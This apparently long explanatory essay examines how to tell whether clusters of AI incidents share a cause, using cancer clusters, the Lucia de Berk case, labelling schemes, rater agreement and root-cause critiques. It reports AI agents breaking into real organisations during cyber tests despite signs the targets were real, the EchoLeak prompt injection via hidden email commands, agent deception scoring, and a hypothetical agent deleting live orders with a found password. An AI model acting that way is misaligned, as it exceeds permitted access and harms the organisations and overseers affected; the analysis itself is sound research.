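The possibility of chance clustering only slightly weakens the argument that Irregular's misconfiguration was a shared cause, because that argument rests mainly on what the companies found out about the tests and very little on how close together the dates were. Google's three break-ins provide some further support, since they also came from a test run by Irregular and, because Google confirmed them only in September, nobody had used them to form the hypothesis. They would be stronger evidence if companies had searched all their tests equally carefully, but by September anyone who had worked with Irregular had good reason to check those tests first.

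### What cancer investigators found

Public health agencies have decades of experience with clusters that the people affected noticed first. In the United States, they may receive more than 1,000 inquiries a year about suspected disease clusters, most about cancer. For *Cancer clusters in the USA* (2012), Goodman, Naiman and colleagues gathered every public report they could find of state and federal investigations between January 1990 and September 2011 that were prompted by community concerns about cancer rates.

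| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | 428 |
| Cancers or groups of cancers that worried residents | 567 |
| Increases that investigators confirmed | 72 (13 percent) |
| Increases linked, with varying certainty, to a suspected exposure | 3 |
| Clear causes | 1 |

The clear cause was asbestos. Around Charleston, South Carolina, cancer of the lining of the lung was four times as common as expected from the state's overall rate, and 12 of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers, so they learned nothing new about its origins even from this one success.

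The other two links are weaker. In Woburn, Massachusetts, researchers compared children with leukaemia to healthy children and estimated each child's exposure to water from two contaminated wells. Risk rose with exposure during the mother's pregnancy. The estimated increase was about eightfold, but the confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 95, which is compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an enormous increase. In Toms River, New Jersey, some prenatal exposures were associated with leukaemia in girls but not in boys, whereas Woburn's original excess had been in boys and not girls. A search through many subgroups tends to turn up a result in one of them by chance, although a real effect can also appear in only one subgroup.

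Goodman and colleagues counted a cluster as confirmed only if the increase was statistically significant for the cancer and the group of people that residents had named at the outset. This kept an agency from going through 20 cancers and reporting the one that stood out. (For Texas, the agency had only to recommend further study.) The rule doesn't fully remove the sharpshooter problem, because residents had named the cancer after noticing the cases. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 567 comparisons would produce about 28 significant increases by chance even if communities had chosen their concerns at random. Because they chose them after noticing cases, chance probably accounts for more than 28 of the 72 confirmed increases.

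The keynote speaker at a national conference in 1989 explained why studies of disease clusters produce no useful results: the clusters are too small and mix different diseases, investigators choose the population after seeing the cases, the suspected exposure is vague, and publicity spoils data collection. Most of these problems would also apply to a monthly rise in "AI incidents" in a public database, where the entries range from fake videos to break-ins and nobody knows how many times AI was used in total.

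Investigators have had much more success explaining clusters of infections and occupational diseases than cancer clusters in neighbourhoods. Gawande (1999), in *Cancer Cluster Myth*, recalls that the surgeon Percivall Pott noticed in 1775 that London's chimney sweeps were getting cancer of the scrotum. Boys often climbed the chimneys naked, and carcinogenic dust collected on their skin. The sweeps were easy to compare with other Londoners because they had a rare disease and an intense exposure that the others didn't share. The incidents in Irregular's tests are more like the sweeps' cancers than a neighbourhood cancer cluster, since break-ins at outside companies during tests are rare and the open connection was specific enough to check.

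### The case of Lucia de Berk

The case of the nurse Lucia de Berk shows the danger of treating an improbable cluster as proof. In March 2003, a court in The Hague sentenced her to life in prison for murdering patients, after an expert witness had calculated that, if only chance was at work, the probability of so many deaths and emergencies during her shifts was 1 in 342 million. In 2004, an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders. A retrial cleared her of all charges in 2010.

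The witness, law psychologist H. Elffers, used the shift records of three wards, which Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) reproduce in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*.

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
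| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

She worked 12 percent of the shifts and was present at 52 percent of the incidents. For each ward, Elffers calculated a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were involved. His calculation treated the incidents as randomly distributed among the shifts. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) explain in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* that it assumed every nurse was equally likely to experience an incident during a shift.

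Elffers then multiplied the three p-values together and wrongly presented the product as another p-value. A nurse with an ordinary record and a p-value of 0.5 in each of ten wards would get a product of about 1 in 1,000 just for having worked in ten wards. When Gill and colleagues pooled the wards and otherwise kept to Elffers' method, they got about 1 in 3.8 million, which is still tiny but around 90 times the probability the court heard.

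The data were a more serious problem, because suspicion of de Berk had helped to produce the numbers that seemed to confirm it. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), medical experts classified some incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been there. Investigators dropped incidents that had occurred outside her shifts, and much of the information came from the memories of colleagues who knew whom the police suspected.

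Elffers tried to avoid the sharpshooter error by multiplying the p-value for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them could have been the one with the bad record. But he assumed that the ward had had an abnormal number of incidents. The ward had had none the year before, and more than eight the year before that. The investigators hadn't learned of the earlier total because the ward had a different name then.

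Gill and colleagues next dropped the assumption that all nurses have the same rate. They let the rate vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution, as in the example of the varying monthly rate above. An innocent nurse with de Berk's 201 shifts would expect 201 × 27 / 1,734, or 3.13, incidents, and the chance of 14 or more is

(3.13 / 4.13)^14 = 0.021,

or about 1 in 49. A Poisson count with the same average and a constant rate would give about 1 in 180,000, so nearly all of the change from that figure comes from letting the rate vary.

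Nurses' incident counts might differ for ordinary reasons. Nurses who check patients more often also find more emergencies, and deaths are more common in the morning, when many full-time nurses are on duty. Green and colleagues think de Berk's apparent excess had much to do with her being more conscientious than many of her colleagues. Similarly, a laboratory with better monitors will find more incidents than one that rarely looks.

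The 1 in 49 figure isn't the true probability either. Gill and colleagues call the variation they assumed modest, but it implies that in two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs of nurses, one would have at least twice the other's rate. They had no measurements of how much nurses differ, and they kept Elffers' unreliable data to isolate the effect of the varying rate. Green and colleagues put the probability as high as 1 in 25. Estimates for the same nurse therefore range from 1 in 25 to 1 in 342 million, and they depend far more on the analysts' assumptions than on the shift records.

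Even a correct p-value in the de Berk case would have been the probability of the evidence if chance was the explanation, not the probability that she was innocent. People often mistake it for the probability that chance is the explanation given the evidence. Calculating that also requires knowing how likely murder was beforehand and how well the alternatives explain the deaths.

Green and colleagues' advice is mostly about how to run the investigation. They recommend that investigators:

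- draw up the full range of possible causes early, with help from a panel that is independent of both the suspect and the hospital;
- keep experts who classify deaths from knowing whether the suspect was on duty;
- report the size of an effect as well as its p-value, and consult professional statisticians throughout.

They wrote this for medical cases and left others to judge where else it applies. Much of it carries over easily to AI incidents. A reviewer deciding whether an agent's action was a violation doesn't need to know which company trained the model, and someone else can remove the name first. An outside panel is useful in both settings because insiders may favor one explanation. Hospital managers may find it easier to accept a bad nurse than a bad staffing decision, and a company may prefer to blame a supplier's configuration rather than its own training methods, or the reverse.

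### What a calculation about chance leaves open

A cluster that chance could easily produce may still have a cause. Suppose a faulty update doubles the company's rate from one incident a month to two. Only about one month in seven would then have four or more incidents, and only one in 60 would have six or more. A team that waited for six to avoid false alarms would almost always miss the faulty update. With so few incidents, a normal-looking count is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and examining each incident is likely to be more informative than counting them.

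When the English doctor Harold Shipman was murdering his patients, the number of deaths was a good reason to investigate, but it couldn't show what had happened to any one patient. Other doctors noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying, but when the police looked into it in 1998, they found too little to charge him. They later learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and then found lethal doses of sedatives and falsified medical records. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in 2000.

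Ruling out chance doesn't establish any particular cause. In 1988 an epidemiologist testified against Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse in Maryland, that the odds of so many cardiac arrests occurring by chance were about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the statistics showed only that she was present. Green and colleagues also describe a cluster of deaths on a ward for newborns in Toronto, where a nurse was suspected until researchers found that new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. On a similar ward in England, a statistician worked out the date on which deaths had begun to rise, and a specialist recognised it as the date when the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula.

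The way people report AI incidents may also explain a cluster. A scan statistic would flag the run of Kosovo cases in the AI Incident Database, because so many would hardly ever fall by chance in a country of fewer than two million people. But no test of chance can show how much of the excess came from the country's election, which may well have led to more fake videos, and how much came from the editor's search for them.

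## Whether the same label means the same cause

Even when a cluster of AI incidents is too large to put down to chance, the incidents can have different causes. Most incident labels describe what happened, and only a few describe why, so incidents with the same label may need different fixes. Similarly, two patients may both have a temperature of 39 degrees, one from influenza and the other from malaria, and a malaria drug won't treat influenza.

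### Harm, behaviour and mechanism

A label can describe the harm an incident did, the observable behaviour, or the mechanism that produced the behaviour. Two of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 get the same labels for harm and behaviour but different labels for mechanism.

| Kind of label | Incident with Opus 4.7 | Incident with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |
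| Behaviour | Carried on despite signs that the target was real | Carried on despite signs that the target was real |
| Mechanism, going by the model's written reasoning | Accepted that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise | Insisted that everything was a simulation |

These two incidents would be grouped together in a database of harms or a database of behaviours, but an engineer would want to separate them because the two models responded differently when Anthropic edited their inputs.

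Outsiders can usually assign a harm label from a news report. A behaviour label requires some record of what the system did, and a mechanism label often requires logs that only the developer has. Public databases therefore contain more harm labels than behaviour or mechanism labels, although harm labels are the least informative about cause.

### What the main schemes record

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed its AI Harm Taxonomy to record harm. Annotators note whether the harm was tangible (an observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible, and add details such as the sector, place and date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports 214 incidents with CSET labels. Annotators still disagreed after several rounds of better definitions and examples,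 partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed.

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, which the AIID also hosts, is designed to identify causes. An annotator records what the system was for, how it worked and which technical failures led to the harm, and marks each label "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than average). Pittaras and McGregor (2022) reported in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that about 49 percent of the labels for the first 41 incidents were known. That figure includes goals, which are nearly always known. If every goal was known, only about 39 percent of the method and failure labels were known.

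Incidents can also share a label because annotators infer the cause of a new incident partly from the labels on earlier ones. In Pittaras and McGregor's example, news reports make it obvious that a system's goal is translation. The annotator retrieves earlier incidents involving translation systems and combines the methods and failure causes assigned to them with expert knowledge to infer the likely causes of the new incident. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a news report, but if an early annotator chose the wrong cause, later annotators are more likely to choose it too. Ten translation incidents with the same label are therefore much weaker evidence of a shared cause than ten independent diagnoses that agree.

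Broad cause labels can also cover quite different failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* discusses an example from Paeth and colleagues in which two self-driving cars of the same type crash, one after braking unexpectedly and the other after misreading a stop sign. A coder could describe both as a collision with injuries caused by distribution shift, meaning that the system met conditions unlike those in its training data. The AIID's editors have proposed a category of "variants" for incidents with the same system, similar harms and the same causative factors. But Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that reports of car crashes often lack the technical details needed to distinguish them, so an editor often can't tell whether the causative factors are the same.

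The OECD's common reporting framework (2025) builds on a definition of an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The definition requires a causal link between the system and the harm but is deliberately broad about what kind, so it covers both a criminal's use of a voice-cloning program and a fault in a hospital's software.

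METR scores the behaviour in each incident in its catalogue, once for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope, and once for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Within each tier, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to achieve, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover. These scores can help someone decide how much monitoring to install, but incidents with different causes can get the same scores. An agent that hid a shortcut because training had rewarded high scores could be rated the same as one that hid it because its instructions were contradictory.

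The scheme in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, is closest to what an investigator of causes needs, because it links each kind of cause to the evidence that would test it. It divides causes into three kinds: system factors, such as training data and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent finds; and cognitive errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions.

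| Kind of factor | What public accounts suggest | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the model filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output | System documentation and change logs |
| Contextual | An attacker placed a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read | The email and the agent's other inputs |
| Cognitive | Copilot took the hidden commands for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway | The model's reasoning and actions |

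All three labels apply to this one incident, so they are not rival explanations. Two incidents that share the label "contextual factor" may have little else in common, since the label covers both a malicious email and a paywall. The labels become useful once an investigator has the evidence in the last column. In the cognitive row, public accounts leave two mechanisms open, which differ in a similar way to Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7.

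### What the law requires

Regulators can demand logs that public databases will not receive, but so far the rules mostly concern whether an AI system was involved in a serious event and deal less with why it failed.

Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider can establish that its system caused an injury long before it knows what was wrong with the system. The provider must also investigate, but the Act doesn't set out a method for finding causes.

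Separate rules apply to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would have companies report the chain of events, as far as they can reconstruct it, and a root-cause analysis describing the system's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. This is the most detailed request for causes in any of these rules, although safety scientists object to root-cause analysis itself. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do one or what information to base it on.

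Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities while reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is required to combine them. If a flaw in one model caused incidents at hospitals in several countries, each authority might see only the incidents in its own country.

The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a few frontier developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. These categories describe harm and behaviour. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, calls for reports to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed the same year lists the first three. A developer could provide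 everything on either list for the Hugging Face break-in without naming a cause.

### Agreement between raters

The most carefully tested behaviour labels come from research on multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work on a task together. The best known are those of the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. They derived 14 kinds of failure, such as "step repetition" and "incorrect verification", from a large set of transcripts. The 14 kinds fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88.

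Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read the same 100 transcripts and decide whether the agent checked its work incorrectly. Both say yes to 40 and no to another 40. They disagree on the last 20, with each saying yes to ten. They agree on 80 percent of the transcripts, but because each says yes half the time, they would agree on 50 percent by chance. Kappa corrects for this, giving κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

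Two methods can agree on a high percentage of cases and still have a low kappa if one answer is much more common than the other. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared its own taxonomy with MAST in two ways on the same 50 failures from GitHub. Matching by type of failure left 33 without a counterpart in MAST, and matching case by case left 39. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, or 72 percent. They would agree on 59 percent by chance, because both usually answer "no counterpart", so kappa is only about 0.32. Most of these failures fell outside MAST under either method, which limits how far its categories can describe agents in general.

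Other studies report less agreement than the original MAST figure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems with one or more of four broad categories. All three chose exactly the same categories in 52 percent of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.574 overall and 0.374 for the category with the least agreement, repeated or stalled progress. The annotators agreed more often on where the failure occurred, and all three picked the same point in the run in 74 percent of cases.

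Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that incidents with the same label share a cause. Two nurses with good thermometers will agree about who has a fever, but even a kappa of 1 between them would not show whether the patients have the same infection. Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake, for instance if both follow the same misleading instructions.

The problem gets worse if people revise the labels until the raters agree. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), language models write a new set of failure labels for each agent system from its own transcripts. Four language-model annotators then apply the draft labels to transcripts that were not used to write them. If their average kappa for broad areas of failure is below 0.75, the program merges overlapping labels, adds missing ones or redraws boundaries,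 and tries again with new transcripts, for up to five rounds. Merging two labels that annotators keep confusing is an easy way to raise agreement, but if the labels describe different mechanisms that look alike in a transcript, merging them removes a distinction an engineer would need.

Cemri and colleagues say this procedure shows that the labels are used consistently, not that they are correct. To check correctness, they compared their labels with those of human experts on a separate set of transcripts and got a kappa of 0.682, against 0.516 for an existing handmade scheme. This is better evidence because the experts had no part in writing the new labels. But it shows only that the labels match experts' descriptions of failures, and the experts had not tried removing the supposed causes.

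They also found that label sets for six domains overlapped by only 14 percent on average. This may mean that agents fail differently in different kinds of work, but some difference is inevitable because the method reserves one of its three groups of labels for domain-specific failures. Either way, two companies that each generated their own labels would find it hard to tell whether their incidents matched.

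### One label with several origins

Checking whether a label corresponds to one cause requires tracing the labelled failures back to where they began. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They had Claude read each full transcript and record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. That fault typically occurred about 18 percent of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared much later.

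"Incorrect verification" applied to 44 of the runs, which began in five different ways:

| What first went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information | 16 |
| An agent made up a fact or a result | 16 |
| One agent passed a garbled task to another | 6 |
| An agent misread or ignored something it had observed | 4 |
| The original instructions were defective | 2 |

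A check failed in every one of these runs, but the runs needed different checks. Those with invented facts needed a check on where each fact came from, and those with garbled tasks needed a check on whether the task was the one the user had set. Different labels could also share a cause. Wrong decisions at the planning stage were among the three most common origins for each of the ten MAST labels that applied to at least five runs.

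Some of this scatter may be noise. Wang and colleagues have no figures for agreement between human annotators, and expect a human check would change some of the origin-type labels. Annotator errors would spread each label over several origins even if it had only one. But the numbers in the table are too evenly spread for a few errors to explain, and the two largest groups are the same size.

Their most solid finding didn't depend on the annotator. In transcripts of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, they repeatedly saw the model provider's content filter reject a request, the directing agent crash, and the surrounding software print a "final answer" that no agent had written. A simple text search found the crash in 26 of 58 runs, 25 of which ended with such an answer. Human labellers had earlier named the agent responsible for each failure. In 21 of those 25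 runs, they had blamed an agent other than the one that crashed, usually the web-browsing agent.

Labels can hide a shared cause as well as suggest one that doesn't exist. Anyone counting the labels would have tried to improve the web-browsing agent. But removing the filter would have prevented all 25 substitute answers, although many of these runs had already gone wrong and might have failed anyway.

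A label may predict failure well without identifying a single cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, "step repetition" appeared in 71 percent of failures and 59 percent of successes, so it is of little use for explaining failure. "Incorrect verification" appeared in 66 percent of failures and only 14 percent of successes, but Wang and colleagues traced that label to five kinds of origin. Incorrect verification may be a late step that many different errors share.

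Comparing labels between systems can also mislead. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, uses MAST's labels to describe failures but not to identify their causes. One reason for caution is that several of the labels apply only if agents communicate. An agent working alone can't ignore another agent's message, so a system without that failure may have had no opportunity for it.

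### Grouping by software

With thousands of incidents, people increasingly let software find the groups. A language model first turns each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is usually their cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A clustering program then collects nearby texts into groups, and a second language model reads examples from each group and writes a name for it. The result is a table of apparently distinct failure modes, with no human having decided that any of them exists.

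*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used this method on harmful chatbot responses. It clustered the texts with k-means, which produces as many groups as the user requests. To choose the number, the researchers tried several and compared their silhouette scores. For each text, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. A high average score means the groups are compact and well separated. The score is undefined for a single group, so it can be used to compare divisions but not to test whether the texts should be divided at all. The procedure always returns at least two groups, even from points scattered evenly across a square.

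Other programs don't force every text into a group. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors by AI systems that write up medical consultations, used one called HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves isolated texts ungrouped. It produced 17 groups. The study lists every setting that could have been different, including the minimum group size of ten, which meant that a failure with only nine examples could not form its own group. The researchers also put the phrase "Failure mode described in this analysis" at the start of every description before computing the embeddings. Without it, the program might have grouped the errors by medical topic.

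That precaution points to the method's main weakness for finding causes, which is that an embedding reflects everything in a text. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, addresses this by comparing articles twice, once in full and once as a short list of extracted facts, such as the people involved, the type of event and its cause. It uses the comparison to find articles about the same event, and for that purpose the comparison works well enough as a first filter. Allmendinger and colleagues, who had a similar aim when they merged three databases, told their language model to keep records separate when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong one erases an incident.

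Finding incidents with the same cause is harder, because the text describes only what the reporter believed the cause was. If journalists blame a break-in on "rogue AI" and engineers blame a similar one on a configuration error, the software will tend to separate them. It will also tend to group incidents by author. METR and Anthropic wrote up most of the incidents in METR's catalogue, so if a program sorted those incidents into two groups, the groups might reflect only the two organizations' writing styles.

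Giving the software complete transcripts avoids relying on reporters, but *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that current embeddings don't capture the structure of an agent's reasoning well. Asking a language model to assign labels directly doesn't reliably help either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models could sometimes recognise broad categories but struggled to judge whether a later reply had really repaired an earlier mistake. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language-model judges given identical inputs and definitions still disagreed about the specific type of failure.

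### Testing a group

A proposed group of incidents is a hypothesis, and there are several inexpensive ways to test it before anyone acts on it.

The easiest check is to repeat the grouping many times, leaving out a random fifth of the incidents each time and varying the program's arbitrary settings. Two incidents that belong together should share a group in nearly every repetition that includes both. If they do so only half the time, the group probably results from the settings. Passing this test is not enough to show a shared cause, because groups based on house style would also be very stable.

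To control for house style, one person can rewrite all the incidents in the same format, without company or model names, and run the program again. They can also check how closely the groups match who wrote the original reports. If one group contains nearly all of METR's write-ups and another nearly all of Anthropic's, the grouping isn't evidence of shared causes unless the same groups appear after the rewriting.

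People can then recode the incidents blind, working from the transcripts without seeing the group names or the labels on similar incidents, because a mistaken cause can spread through those labels under the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme. They should also code successful runs mixed in with the failures, and have "unknown" as an option. Without that option, a coder with too little evidence has to guess, and two coders with the same preconceptions will often make the same guess.

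The hardest test of a group is whether it helps predict something about cases that played no part in forming it. Suppose an analyst groups several incidents under "the agent believed it was in a simulation". If that belief caused the incidents, strong evidence that the target is real should stop the next agent with that label more often than it stops agents without it. The analyst has to write down the prediction before reading the new transcript, because otherwise almost any outcome can be made to fit. A proper check requires changing the evidence and running the agent again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a related test for single steps of a run.

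A rough version of this is possible with Google's three break-ins, which came to light after the others. They fit the label "break-ins during Irregular's tests" but not "the agent carried on after concluding that the target was real", because Google says Gemini stopped each time.

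## What safety science says against root causes

A label for the mechanism behind an incident is only as reliable as the investigation that produced it. Most organisations investigate serious failures with some form of root-cause analysis, which works back from an incident to the conditions that investigators judge to have produced it. Hospitals, factories and software companies all use it, but many accident researchers distrust it. Their objections matter for clusters of AI incidents because people often infer a shared cause by comparing the root causes reported in separate investigations.

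### From timeline to recommendation

A typical analysis starts with a timeline. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that clears old records out of a test database every night, and one night it deletes 40,000 real orders.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 15:00 | An engineer retires the test database and doesn't update the agent's instructions |
| 22:00 | The agent starts its task and can't find the test database |
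| 22:03 | It finds a password in a settings file and opens the live database with it |
| 22:05 | It writes that this is probably the test database under a new name |
| 22:06 | It deletes every order older than 30 days and reports success |
| Tuesday 08:30 | Customer service notices that orders are missing |

The investigators then ask why the last bad event happened, why its cause happened, and so on. Taiichi Ohno, an architect of Toyota's production system, taught that asking "why" five times makes both the problem and its solution clear. Two competent people can do this with the same timeline and end up in different places:

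| | An infrastructure engineer | A specialist in model training |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the shop lose the orders? | The agent deleted them from the live database | The agent deleted them from the live database |
| Why? | The password it found worked there | It took the live database for the test one |
| Why? | The test and live systems had the same password | When its target was missing, it looked for a substitute |
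| Why? | Someone set up both systems from one template | Its training rewarded finishing tasks and rarely rewarded stopping |
| Why? | Nobody reviews access when the shop adds a system | Almost all of its training tasks had a solution |
| Recommendation | Separate the passwords and review access | Train on tasks where the right answer is to stop |

Neither investigator has made a mistake. On Woodward's account, both final answers are causes, since changing either could have saved the orders. But suppose a second shop has a similar accident. If the engineer investigates one accident and the training specialist the other, they will list different root causes and the accidents will look unrelated. If the engineer investigates both, and both shops reused passwords, the engineer will list passwords as the root cause each time and leave out the training.

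A more careful analysis draws a causal tree, which keeps all the branches. In the shop, the deletion required four things together:

deletion = target missing AND agent substitutes another AND password works AND nothing asks for confirmation.

Each of the four has its own causes further down the tree, and the investigators choose one or more places in it to recommend a change.

*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) traces several chains of whys for a hospital patient who received another patient's medicine. One chain runs from an unchecked wristband through a broken wristband printer to the printer's poor design. A second also starts with the wristband but ends with managers who didn't see "non-clinical" equipment as critical to safety. A third runs from two patients with similar names in one room, through a staff shortage and a norovirus outbreak, to a culture of getting the job done.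 The full causal tree has 30 pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors.

Card calculates that a five-whys analysis would therefore identify less than 3 percent of the opportunities for improvement. That figure counts every cause equally, which is wrong by Card's own argument. A device that stopped staff from giving medicine without scanning the wristband would prevent this error whatever had gone wrong earlier, so fixing one well-chosen cause out of 75 may help more than fixing most of the others together. The better objection is that the five-whys method always picks the most distant cause, and there is no reason to expect that to be the best place to intervene.

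According to Card, the most popular teaching example for the method also gets key facts wrong. In the usual version, harsh cleaning chemicals were wearing away the Washington Monument. Cleaners used them to remove pigeon droppings, the pigeons came for spiders, the spiders came for midges, and the midges came because the monument's lights went on first at dusk. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. Card says the building was really the Lincoln Memorial, water did the damage, and pigeons had nothing to do with it. The delay did cut the number of midges by about 85 percent, but tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the earlier lighting time was restored.

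### Jointly sufficient conditions

The best-known argument against root causes comes from *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), by the physician Richard Cook. Cook observes that hospitals, power stations and transport systems have many layers of defence, so a single fault rarely gets through them all. An accident needs several small faults together, each necessary but none sufficient alone. He concludes that nobody can isolate a single root cause, and that people name one because they have a social need to blame something specific.

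*Each necessary but only jointly sufficient (2012)* applies this to software outages. It also suggests that investigations settle on one cause partly because engineers who are uncomfortable discussing mistakes want the investigation to be over, and a simple cause ends it sooner.

Cook's premise is easier to accept than his conclusion. If every condition was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so each one was a real cause. The premise only rules out calling one of them the sole cause. Even "necessary" is sometimes too strong. If the shop's agent hadn't found that password, it might have found another way in, so removing the password might not have prevented the accident.

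Cook also argues that the hidden faults in a complex system change constantly, so the exact combination behind the last accident was unlikely to recur even without a fix. A fix aimed at the final step therefore does little to prevent future accidents, and it may add complexity that creates new faults.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation at a large hospital in which the patient received the wrong lens. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, that an assistant had brought the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a new protocol making the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, ran training, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had selected.

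The same accident did happen again, but this time the surgeon made the mistake. The new protocol guarded against an assistant's mistakes by relying on the surgeon, so it offered little protection against the surgeon's own. A database would give both operations the same label, and an investigator looking for a shared cause would have to examine what allowed a wrong lens to reach the patient, not just who picked it.

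### Finding what one looks for

The two investigators of the shop's accident stopped at different causes because they had different ideas of how accidents happen. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined the ideas behind eight accident investigation manuals. All eight used a complex but linear model, in which causes lead to effects step by step, and they generally directed investigators towards people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and his co-authors argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that those causes then typically become the things to fix.

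This study of manuals can't show how closely investigators follow them or how much their findings would change under another model. A follow-up, *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010), examined how considerations other than causes shape the recommendations.

If ten organisations investigate a cluster of incidents using the same manual, their reports will tend to name the same kinds of cause, and this similarity is easy to mistake for evidence of a shared cause. Even accidents that should cast doubt on the manual may not do so. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that major accidents have proved the prevailing models of safety wrong, at least until someone explained the accident in hindsight as fitting an existing model.

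Peerally and colleagues are more concerned with how people carry out the analyses. They think the method has promise but has consistently disappointed in health care. Local teams usually do the work, whereas aviation would send specialist investigators. The teams have 60 days to finish in Britain and 45 in the United States. Colleagues have to keep working together afterwards, so a team may stop at a cause that suits everyone and that the hospital can fix. The recommendations tend to be reminders and other weak measures, and by various estimates hospitals implement only 45 to 70 percent of them.

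Two of Peerally and colleagues' complaints apply to the cyber-testing incidents. The first is that some causes lie with a supplier the investigating organisation doesn't control, as Irregular's misconfiguration did for Meta. The second is that hospitals analyse each incident by itself, so nobody sees what recurs. Peerally and colleagues want organisations to analyse incidents in aggregate, because a badly designed product may only stand out when someone compares many cases from many hospitals. But if each investigation stopped at a convenient cause, the pattern across the reports will reflect where the investigators chose to stop.

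### Hindsight

Investigators also know the outcome of the incident they are studying. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of this knowledge in experiments published in 1975. In one, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of the outcomes had happened.

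| Outcome | Average estimate by students who weren't told an outcome | Average estimate by students told that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

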